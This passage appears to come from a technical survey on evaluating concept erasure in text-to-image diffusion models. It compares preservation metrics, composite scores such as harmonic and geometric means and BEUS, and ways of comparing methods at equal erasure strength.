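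ResAlign's safety-first variant lost 6% on the T2I-CompBench++ mean but 41% on the rewritten prompts, which are closer to the erased concept. MACE lost 17% and 37%. Receler lost 7% and 4%, so the damage wasn't always greater near the erased concept. A company that erases nudity presumably still wants pictures of clothed people, but the three models' COCO FID scores were too similar (18.18 to 18.82) to show which of them had trouble with such pictures.

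### When the prompt names the target

Successfully erasing a concept doesn't settle what the model should generate when a prompt combines that concept with other things. Given the prompt "Mickey Mouse is eating a burger", the image shouldn't show Mickey, but it should probably still show someone eating a burger.

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Six-CD*, call this in-prompt retainability. Their dataset has two versions of every prompt, one complete and one with the target deleted. The erased model draws an image $x$ from the complete version. The in-prompt CLIP score then compares that image with the shortened version, $p_{\text{rest}}$:

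$$\text{in-prompt score} = \cos\big(u(x_{\text{full}}),\, v(p_{\text{rest}})\big)$$

Here $u$ is CLIP's vector for the image and $v$ is its vector for the text. In one of their examples, the prompt describes Iron Man in his armor watching fireworks by a lake. After SDD erased Iron Man, the fireworks were missing from the picture too. An ordinary CLIP score on harmless prompts would not detect this, because those prompts don't involve the target.

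To validate the score, Ren and colleagues showed 15 people 50 pairs of images, each pair made from the same prompt by two different erasure methods, and asked which image better matched the shortened prompt. The participants' choices agreed with the in-prompt score 86.9% of the time, and 95.2% of the time when the two images' scores differed by more than 0.03. That is good agreement for a CLIP score, but CLIP is still weak on relations. A picture of a man standing next to a burger would probably score almost as well as one of a man eating it.

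Ren and colleagues tested ten methods and found that the in-prompt score was lower than the CLIP score on harmless prompts for every method and every kind of target. Because different prompts might explain the gap, they also scored images generated from the shortened prompts. The gap remained in almost all cases. In separate tests on DPO-Diffusion, a variant of Stable Diffusion, the CLIP score on harmless prompts was 0.331 and the in-prompt score was 0.240 after the method EMCID erased copyrighted characters.

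Part of this gap would exist without any erasure. An unedited model's picture of Mickey eating a burger contains Mickey, whom the shortened prompt doesn't mention, so it would also score lower than a picture made from "eating a burger" alone. The gap measures damage only after the base model's gap is subtracted. Incomplete erasure also lowers the in-prompt score, since a target that still appears is content the shortened prompt doesn't mention.

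MACE lost the most on both kinds of prompt. Ren and colleagues suspect the cause is segmentation, which MACE uses to focus training on the target's region of an image and which may lead it to neglect the rest. They note that MACE did well on art styles, where they ran it without segmentation. This gives their explanation some support, but styles also differ from objects in other ways that could account for the result.

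Moon and colleagues tested the same ability with a selective alignment score like the one in *Mosaic*, the share of the prompt's contents, apart from the erased concept, that a vision-language model finds in the picture. Averaged over celebrities, styles and characters, unedited Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.564, so it left out more than two in five of the requested things. Four of the seven methods scored higher, led by Concept Ablation at 0.601. Receler scored lowest, at 0.497.

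Moon and colleagues suggest that drawing the target makes the rest of the scene harder, so a model that skips it has an easier task. This is consistent with GenEval's finding that older models struggle with two objects. If so, an erased model that scores the same as the base model may still have some damage, because skipping the target should have raised its score.

Both tests check only which objects appear. SEE found that when a couch is erased, its color often ends up on the potted plant, but a blue plant still passes a question about whether there's a plant. EraseEval's $M_1$ also covers prompts that name the target, but its similarity scores between descriptions are nearly the same for a working model and a broken one.

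### Preference scores on the same COCO images

Moon and colleagues also scored the images that their models drew from 30,000 COCO captions with the preference model ImageReward. According to *Half-order Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Model* (2025), its makers trained it on 137,000 expert comparisons that considered match with the text, image fidelity and harmlessness. FID and ImageReward here rate the same kind of output, from the same captions, so different prompts can't explain a disagreement between them. Higher is better for ImageReward, and scores can be negative:

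| Model | FID, celebrities | ImageReward, celebrities | FID, unsafe content | ImageReward, unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 13.20 | 0.172 | 13.20 | 0.172 |
| UCE | 13.71 | 0.211 | 13.95 | 0.190 |
| Concept Ablation | 13.92 | 0.102 | 16.39 | 0.116 |
| Receler | 13.92 | 0.053 | 15.88 | −0.066 |
| MACE | 12.98 | 0.010 | 22.15 | −1.403 |
| ESD | 14.00 | −0.014 | 15.73 | −0.284 |
| Selective Amnesia | 23.65 | −0.197 | 53.38 | −0.781 |

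After erasing a celebrity, MACE had a better FID than the base model but a much worse ImageReward. The same happened when it erased styles and characters. The images generated from COCO captions in this test showed damage that FID did not detect.

Four of the methods in this table, UCE, Receler, ESD and MACE, also appear in the study by Komaei Koma and colleagues. For unsafe content, ImageReward ranks the four in that order, with UCE best, and so do the T2I-CompBench++ means after nudity erasure. FID ranks ESD first and UCE third. The agreement between the two more informative measures is encouraging, although ImageReward and part of T2I-CompBench++ both rely on the BLIP model and might share its errors.

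The table also suggests that erasing nudity is unusually damaging. With MACE, ESD, Receler and Selective Amnesia, erasing unsafe content did more damage than erasing a celebrity. "Nudity" has no single name for an edit to remove, so methods tend to make broader changes. The losses that Komaei Koma and colleagues measured are probably larger than those from erasing one painter or cartoon character.

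UCE scored 0.012 to 0.039 higher than the base model on ImageReward for all four kinds of target. With 30,000 images, this is unlikely to be sampling noise. The edit may have changed the look of the pictures in a way that raises the score without making them follow prompts better.

### Question-answering tests and newer models

*Locality-Aware Continual Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) uses the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL to answer yes-or-no questions about images generated after several successive erasures. It scores related concepts, such as Impressionism when Van Gogh is erased, separately from unrelated ones. In its sample pictures, ESD-x had almost entirely lost the concepts it was meant to keep after ten erasures, while two methods designed for sequences of erasures declined but did not collapse. This broadly agrees with the composition tests, though sample pictures don't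 measure the size of the decline.

*EraseFlow* also scores images with questions, but its Total Score is the share of correct answers over all questions, including those on whether the target is gone. Suppose 10 of 50 questions concern the target. The base model always draws the target and gets 38 of the other 40 questions right, while the erased model never draws it and gets 30 right. The Total Score rises from 0.76 to 0.80, although accuracy on the other 40 falls from 0.95 to 0.75. Reporting the two groups of questions separately would make the drop visible.

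A common toolkit could make such tests routine. *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026), released in September, evaluates 12 erasure techniques with nine metrics. These include FID, CLIP score and TIFA, in which a language model writes questions from each prompt and another model answers them from the image. Its public leaderboard covers nudity, and nearly all its techniques run on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Support for newer models such as Stable Diffusion XL is planned.

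Studies of newer models, such as *FlowErase-RL* and the one by Zhang and colleagues, have often used only FID and CLIP score, though *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models* adds SSIM. In same-seed examples by Li and colleagues, some scene details changed along with the target, and an average CLIP score doesn't explain those changes. Of the five methods Ren and colleagues tried on Stable Diffusion 3, ESD and SPM left copyrighted characters in 100% of the test images, so preservation scores for those models are weak evidence of how much a successful erasure would harm the model's other capabilities.

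Composition tests would be more informative on these models because they have more ability to lose. On T2I-CompBench++, Stable Diffusion 3 scored 0.813 for color and 0.320 for 2D spatial prompts, and FLUX.1-schnell scored 0.741 and 0.286. All four scores are at least about twice Stable Diffusion 1.4's. Even Stable Diffusion XL, from 2023, got 15% of GenEval's position prompts right, which is 60 images instead of 13. A 38.5% fall would then be 23 images, or about 2.5 standard errors.

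## Weighing erasure against preservation in one score

An unedited model preserves everything, so a good preservation score means little unless the reader also knows how much the method erased. In the nudity tests by Komaei Koma and colleagues, SPM and Forget-Me-Not kept composition scores close to the base model's, but SPM removed nudity from only 59% of the images and Forget-Me-Not from only 32%. In a test that erased many celebrities, Lu and colleagues likewise found that Forget-Me-Not, Concept Ablation and Safe Latent Diffusion had high specificity because they erased so little. Strong erasure doesn't always reduce preservation much, though. ACE removed nudity from 99.5% of the images and matched the base model's average on T2I-CompBench++.

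Many papers therefore fold erasure and preservation into one score.

### Harmonic and geometric means

For objects, Lu and colleagues combine three accuracies, each between 0 and 1. $Acc_e$ is how often a classifier still finds the erased object, $Acc_g$ is the same for its synonyms, and $Acc_s$ is the accuracy on other objects. The score is their harmonic mean, after turning the first two around so that higher is better:

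$$H_o = \frac{3}{(1-Acc_e)^{-1} + (Acc_s)^{-1} + (1-Acc_g)^{-1}}$$

For celebrities they drop the synonyms and use 2 as the numerator. For EraseBench, *Erasing More Than Intended?* uses the three-part version. In EraseEval, Fuchi and Takagi use a geometric mean of their four scores:

$$M = \sqrt[4]{M_1 \cdot M_2 \cdot M_3 \cdot M_4}$$

The geometric and harmonic means both give a low score to a method that fails badly on one part, but the harmonic mean is much lower. If three parts are 1 and the fourth is 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.75, the geometric mean is 0.32 and the harmonic mean is 0.04. The harmonic mean of $n$ parts is at most $n$ times the smallest one. If a part is zero, the geometric mean is zero and the harmonic mean involves a division by zero. *Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models* (2025) avoids dividing by zero by adding a small constant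 to the denominator of its harmonic mean.

The geometric mean changes very quickly when one of its components is close to zero. SDD has an $M_4$ of zero, so its overall score on objects is also zero, but it would have scored 0.21 with an $M_4$ of 0.01 and 0.37 with 0.1. The point at which Fuchi and Takagi cut $M_4$ off can therefore greatly change the overall score of a model that is broken either way.

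For artists' styles, Lu and colleagues subtract the CLIP score on erased artists from the CLIP score on retained ones. This works less well, because two low scores can give the same difference as two high ones. After erasing 100 artists, ESD-u got −0.11, with CLIP scores of about 19.6 on both groups, while the unedited model got −0.73, with scores of about 29. UCE ranked second of the seven methods at 4.39 even though the model had collapsed, with its FID on COCO captions rising from 14.04 to 77.72 and its CLIP score there falling from 31.34 to 19.17.

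### How Receler beats UCE

EraseBench's results for visually similar objects show what a harmonic mean rewards. The table gives each part in the form that enters the formula, as a percentage where higher is better:

| Model | Target no longer recognized | Paraphrases no longer recognized | Similar objects still correct | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receler | 91.9 | 80.0 | 65.4 | 77.6 |
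| UCE | 58.2 | 31.7 | 82.7 | 49.3 |
| Base model | 13.5 | 9.8 | 85.0 | 16.0 |

The paraphrases are other names for the target or kinds of it, such as "kitten" and "tabby" for "cat". For Receler the sum is

$$\frac{3}{1/0.919 + 1/0.800 + 1/0.654} = \frac{3}{3.867} \approx 0.776$$

and for UCE it is $3/6.082 \approx 0.493$. Receler has the best score of the five methods and UCE has the worst, although Receler lost about 20 points of accuracy on similar objects and UCE lost 2.3.

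Ranking Receler above UCE is reasonable if erasure matters most, since UCE often still drew a recognizable target. But the gap between their scores is larger than most readers would guess from the component metrics. Receler's score would have matched UCE's only if its accuracy on similar objects had fallen to 27%, compared with 85% for the base model.

One cause is that two of the three parts measure erasure. Without the paraphrases, the harmonic means would be 76 for Receler and 68 for UCE, so the gap would shrink from 28 points to 8. Another is that the weight of each part depends on how low it already is. A small change in part $x_i$ changes the harmonic mean $H$ by

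$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial x_i} = \frac{H^2}{n\,x_i^2}$$

times as much. For UCE, one more point on paraphrases would add 0.81 points to the score, and one more point on similar objects would add 0.12. A developer who tuned UCE to raise this score would therefore work on paraphrases and could let the neighbors get worse.

The harmonic mean does drop when the losses on neighboring concepts are severe. Receler's accuracy on similar artists was only 22.8%, and its score there was 41.0, the lowest of the five methods. UCE scored 60.0.

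The choice of neighbors to test can also reverse how methods rank. *Fine-Grained Erasure* erased nine species or breeds of dog, flower and bird, one at a time. It tested the five classes whose generated images were most similar to the target's, and its harmonic mean does not include paraphrases. Receler erased every target completely but kept only 0.1% to 6.3% accuracy on the neighbors. UCE beat it on all nine targets. With the Welsh springer spaniel erased, Receler kept 2.4% and scored 4.7, while UCE kept 42% and scored about 59. In *CRCE* (2025), Receler's accuracy on the objects it should have kept was 8.7%. The harmonic mean can't correct for such differences between tests.

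Opposite failures can also get nearly the same score. In an experiment on MACE's components, Lu and colleagues erased 100 celebrities with two incomplete versions of the method. One left the erased celebrities recognizable in 67.8% of images and the retained ones in 85.1%. The other almost never drew an erased celebrity, but it drew the retained ones correctly only 32.2% of the time. The two versions had harmonic means of 46.7 and 48.7.

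### When one part barely varies

EraseEval's two preservation scores are close to 1 for almost every method, so they have little effect on how most methods rank against each other. Ranking the methods on objects by $M_1$ and $M_2$ alone keeps the ten working methods in the same order, except that LocoEdit and Forget-Me-Not, which are nearly tied, swap places. SDD, however, would jump from last place to second. In practice, the preservation scores serve as a pass-or-fail check for collapse, and the rest of the ranking depends on how well each method handles prompts that name or hint at the target.

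The two nearly constant parts also narrow the gaps between overall scores. Receler scores 0.877 overall and ESD scores 0.617, but the geometric mean of $M_1$ and $M_2$ is 0.79 for Receler and 0.38 for ESD.

A score called BEUS, from *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, has a related problem. It is the harmonic mean of two rescaled quantities, the attack success rate (ASR, the percentage of attempts that bring the target back) and FID:

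$$\mathrm{ASR}_{sc} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{ASR}}{100}, \qquad \mathrm{FID}_{sc} = \frac{1}{1+\log(1+\mathrm{FID})}$$

The base model's FID in that paper is 14.23, which rescales to 0.27 if the logarithm is natural. A method that erased perfectly and left FID unchanged would therefore score only 0.42 out of 1. The rescaling also sets how the score trades erasure against image quality. Starting from an ASR of 10% and an FID of 14.24, raising FID to 20.38 lowers the score as much as raising ASR to about 31%, and there is no obvious reason to choose that rate.

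The formula can be tried on the nudity results of Komaei Koma and colleagues, counting the prompts that still produced nudity as successful attacks:

| Model | Nudity removed | FID | Change in T2I-CompBench++ mean | BEUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 99.5% | 18.34 | 0% | 0.40 |
| AdvUnlearn | 100% | 18.48 | −37% | 0.40 |
| EraseDiff | 100% | 73.11 | −84% | 0.32 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 32% | 17.71 | −4% | 0.28 |

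ACE and AdvUnlearn tie because BEUS measures preservation only with FID, which reflects almost none of AdvUnlearn's trouble with composition. EraseDiff beats Forget-Me-Not even though it can hardly draw anything. According to the paper's supplement, the full BEUS calculation also uses the CLIP score, KID and LPIPS, which might separate ACE from AdvUnlearn, but the supplement doesn't give the formula for combining them.

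### Comparing methods at equal erasure strength

Most erasure methods have a setting that controls their strength, so each method can produce a whole range of results. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* shows this for its own method, which it used to erase 100 celebrities at several settings of an erasure weight:

| Erasure weight | Erased celebrities still recognized | Retained celebrities recognized | Harmonic mean | FID on COCO |
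|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 7.70% | 93.48% | 92.89 | 17.61 |
| 900 | 3.44% | 94.42% | 95.48 | 18.33 |
| 1,000 | 2.85% | 93.25% | 95.16 | 19.01 |
| 1,200 | 2.03% | 89.73% | 93.67 | 19.69 |

The paper uses 900, which also has the highest harmonic mean. If a rival method leaves 2% of the erased celebrities recognizable, the fair comparison is with the last row, where the share of retained celebrities that are recognizable is almost five points lower than at 900.

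To compare methods this way, an evaluator picks a level of erasure, adjusts each method until it reaches that level on the same prompts, and then compares preservation. If no setting hits the level exactly, the evaluator can estimate the result from the two nearest settings. In the strength test by Gandikota and colleagues, ESD erased 83% of nudity at its weak setting, with a 7% loss on ordinary objects, and 92% at its strong setting, with a 34% loss. A straight line between those points gives an estimated loss of about 28% at 90% erasure. A rival that erased 90% with a 15% loss would preserve less than ESD at its weak setting, but clearly more than ESD at equal erasure. The straight line is an assumption, and testing a few settings in between would make the estimate much more reliable.

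*Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* plots erasure on one axis and preservation on the other, and varies the strength of each method that has a strength setting, so readers can compare methods at any level of erasure. A method without a strength setting appears as a single point, and the other methods have to be adjusted to match it. The paper reports that its method is Pareto-optimal for celebrities, styles and copyrighted characters or products, meaning that no other method does better on one axis without doing worse on the other. For nudity, it roughly ties with DUO, an older method.

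A plot of erasure against preservation is sometimes unnecessary because one method does better on both. In *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, CARE removed Snoopy more thoroughly than AdaVD did, judging by the CLIP score for the target (19.42 against 20.28, where lower is better), and changed all five retained concepts less. When the two methods erased Snoopy and Mickey Mouse together, CARE did better on Snoopy but worse on Mickey (22.55 against 19.93). CARE still changed the retained concepts less, but its weaker erasure of Mickey could explain part of that advantage.

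A looser approach is to leave out methods that erase too little. One comparison in *Fine-Grained Erasure* apparently covers only methods that leave the target recognizable in at most 20% of images. This removes the worst distortions from the comparison, but a method at 0% and one at 19% still differ in how much they erase.

Evaluators also have to decide which erasure test should be equal. In *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, three methods look the same after nudity erasure when the prompts ask for it directly:

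| Method | Nudity on direct prompts | Nudity under the CCE attack | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Ablation | 2.15% | 67.02% | 14.24 |
| AdaVD | 2.11% | 86.28% | 15.51 |
| STEREO | 2.15% | 5.43% | 16.71 |

On direct prompts, STEREO seems to damage the model without any benefit, since Concept Ablation erases as much with a better FID. But STEREO is the only one of the three methods that resists the CCE attack, which searches for a new text vector that brings the target back. Someone worried about determined misuse should therefore compare preservation among methods that erase equally well under attack, while someone who only wants ordinary prompts to behave can compare methods that erase equally well on direct prompts.

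### A limit on the loss, and the worst neighbor

Another option is to set the largest acceptable loss of capability and choose the method that erases the most within that limit. Some papers do this informally. Lu and colleagues accept any FID and CLIP score within "a reasonable range", because fine-tuning moves both scores up or down without a consistent trend. *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) treats a CLIP score above 30 as a minimal drop from the base model's 31.5.

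The 1.5-point limit is looser than it sounds. The UCE model that collapsed after 1,000 erasures still scored 16.79, so the score would drop by 1.5 points if about one caption in ten produced an image as bad as that model's. A limit on lost accuracy for neighboring concepts, such as five percentage points, would be easier to interpret.

A measured loss below the limit isn't enough to show that a model is within it, because the test may be too small to tell. Suppose the limit is 5 points and the measured loss is 4, with a standard error of 2. The true loss could plausibly be 8. The upper end of the confidence interval has to be below the limit. This requirement also gives researchers a reason to run larger tests, whereas a small test ordinarily helps a method because the damage is less likely to be statistically significant.

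The limit should also apply to the worst-affected neighbor, because an average can hide a concept that has nearly vanished. In EraseBench, after ESD erased "cat", accuracy fell from 100% to 94% for tigers, from 94% to 75% for lynxes and from 84% to 42% for panthers. The average loss of 22 points is close to the loss for lynxes, but far above the 6 points for tigers and far below the 42 for panthers. After AdvUnlearn erased "goat", accuracy fell only from 99% to 95% for sheep, but from 46% to 14% for ibexes.

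The measured loss on the worst neighbor is noisy, however, and it tends to grow as a study tests more neighbors. If an edit does no harm, the model draws every neighbor correctly 80% of the time, and the study tests 100 neighbors with ten images each from the original and edited models, the worst neighbor will typically appear to lose about 45 points by chance alone. Retesting the worst few with new seeds fixes this with few extra images, since real damage will show up again and most chance losses won't.

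### Whether to use a single number

The best argument for a single score is that it requires papers to report both erasure and preservation. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* criticizes the usual practice of listing robustness and utility separately, which makes it hard to tell whether a method balances them. With 15 methods, several targets and four kinds of attack, few readers can weigh all the results unaided. A harmonic or geometric mean also gives low scores to the two trivial solutions, an unedited model and one that draws only black images. An arithmetic mean would not, since black images would average 67% on EraseBench's three parts, ahead of UCE's 58%.

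Every formula that combines erasure and preservation gives some weight to lost abilities, and the right weight depends on the user's purpose. A company that must remove a real person's face might accept damage to a few similar faces. An illustrator who wants one style removed from a shared model probably wouldn't accept losing the whole art movement it belongs to. The weight is also hard to see, since it depends on the number of component scores, how they are rescaled and how low each one already is.

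A combined score also misses anything its components don't measure. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure* uses a weight to protect general image quality. Reducing that weight from 50 to 20 barely changed the harmonic mean for celebrities (95.48 against 95.46), but FID on COCO captions worsened from 18.33 to 21.05. Someone tuning on the harmonic mean alone would have had no reason to prefer either setting.

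A composite score seems useful for sorting a long list of methods, as long as its component scores and the base model's score appear next to it, but it is a poor basis for choosing a model to release. Reporting more than one composite helps a little. *SELECT* reports the usual harmonic mean, which covers unrelated concepts, and a second one for concepts close to the target. A large gap between the two would suggest damage near the target, but low values on both could still mean either that the model is broken or that it has barely changed.
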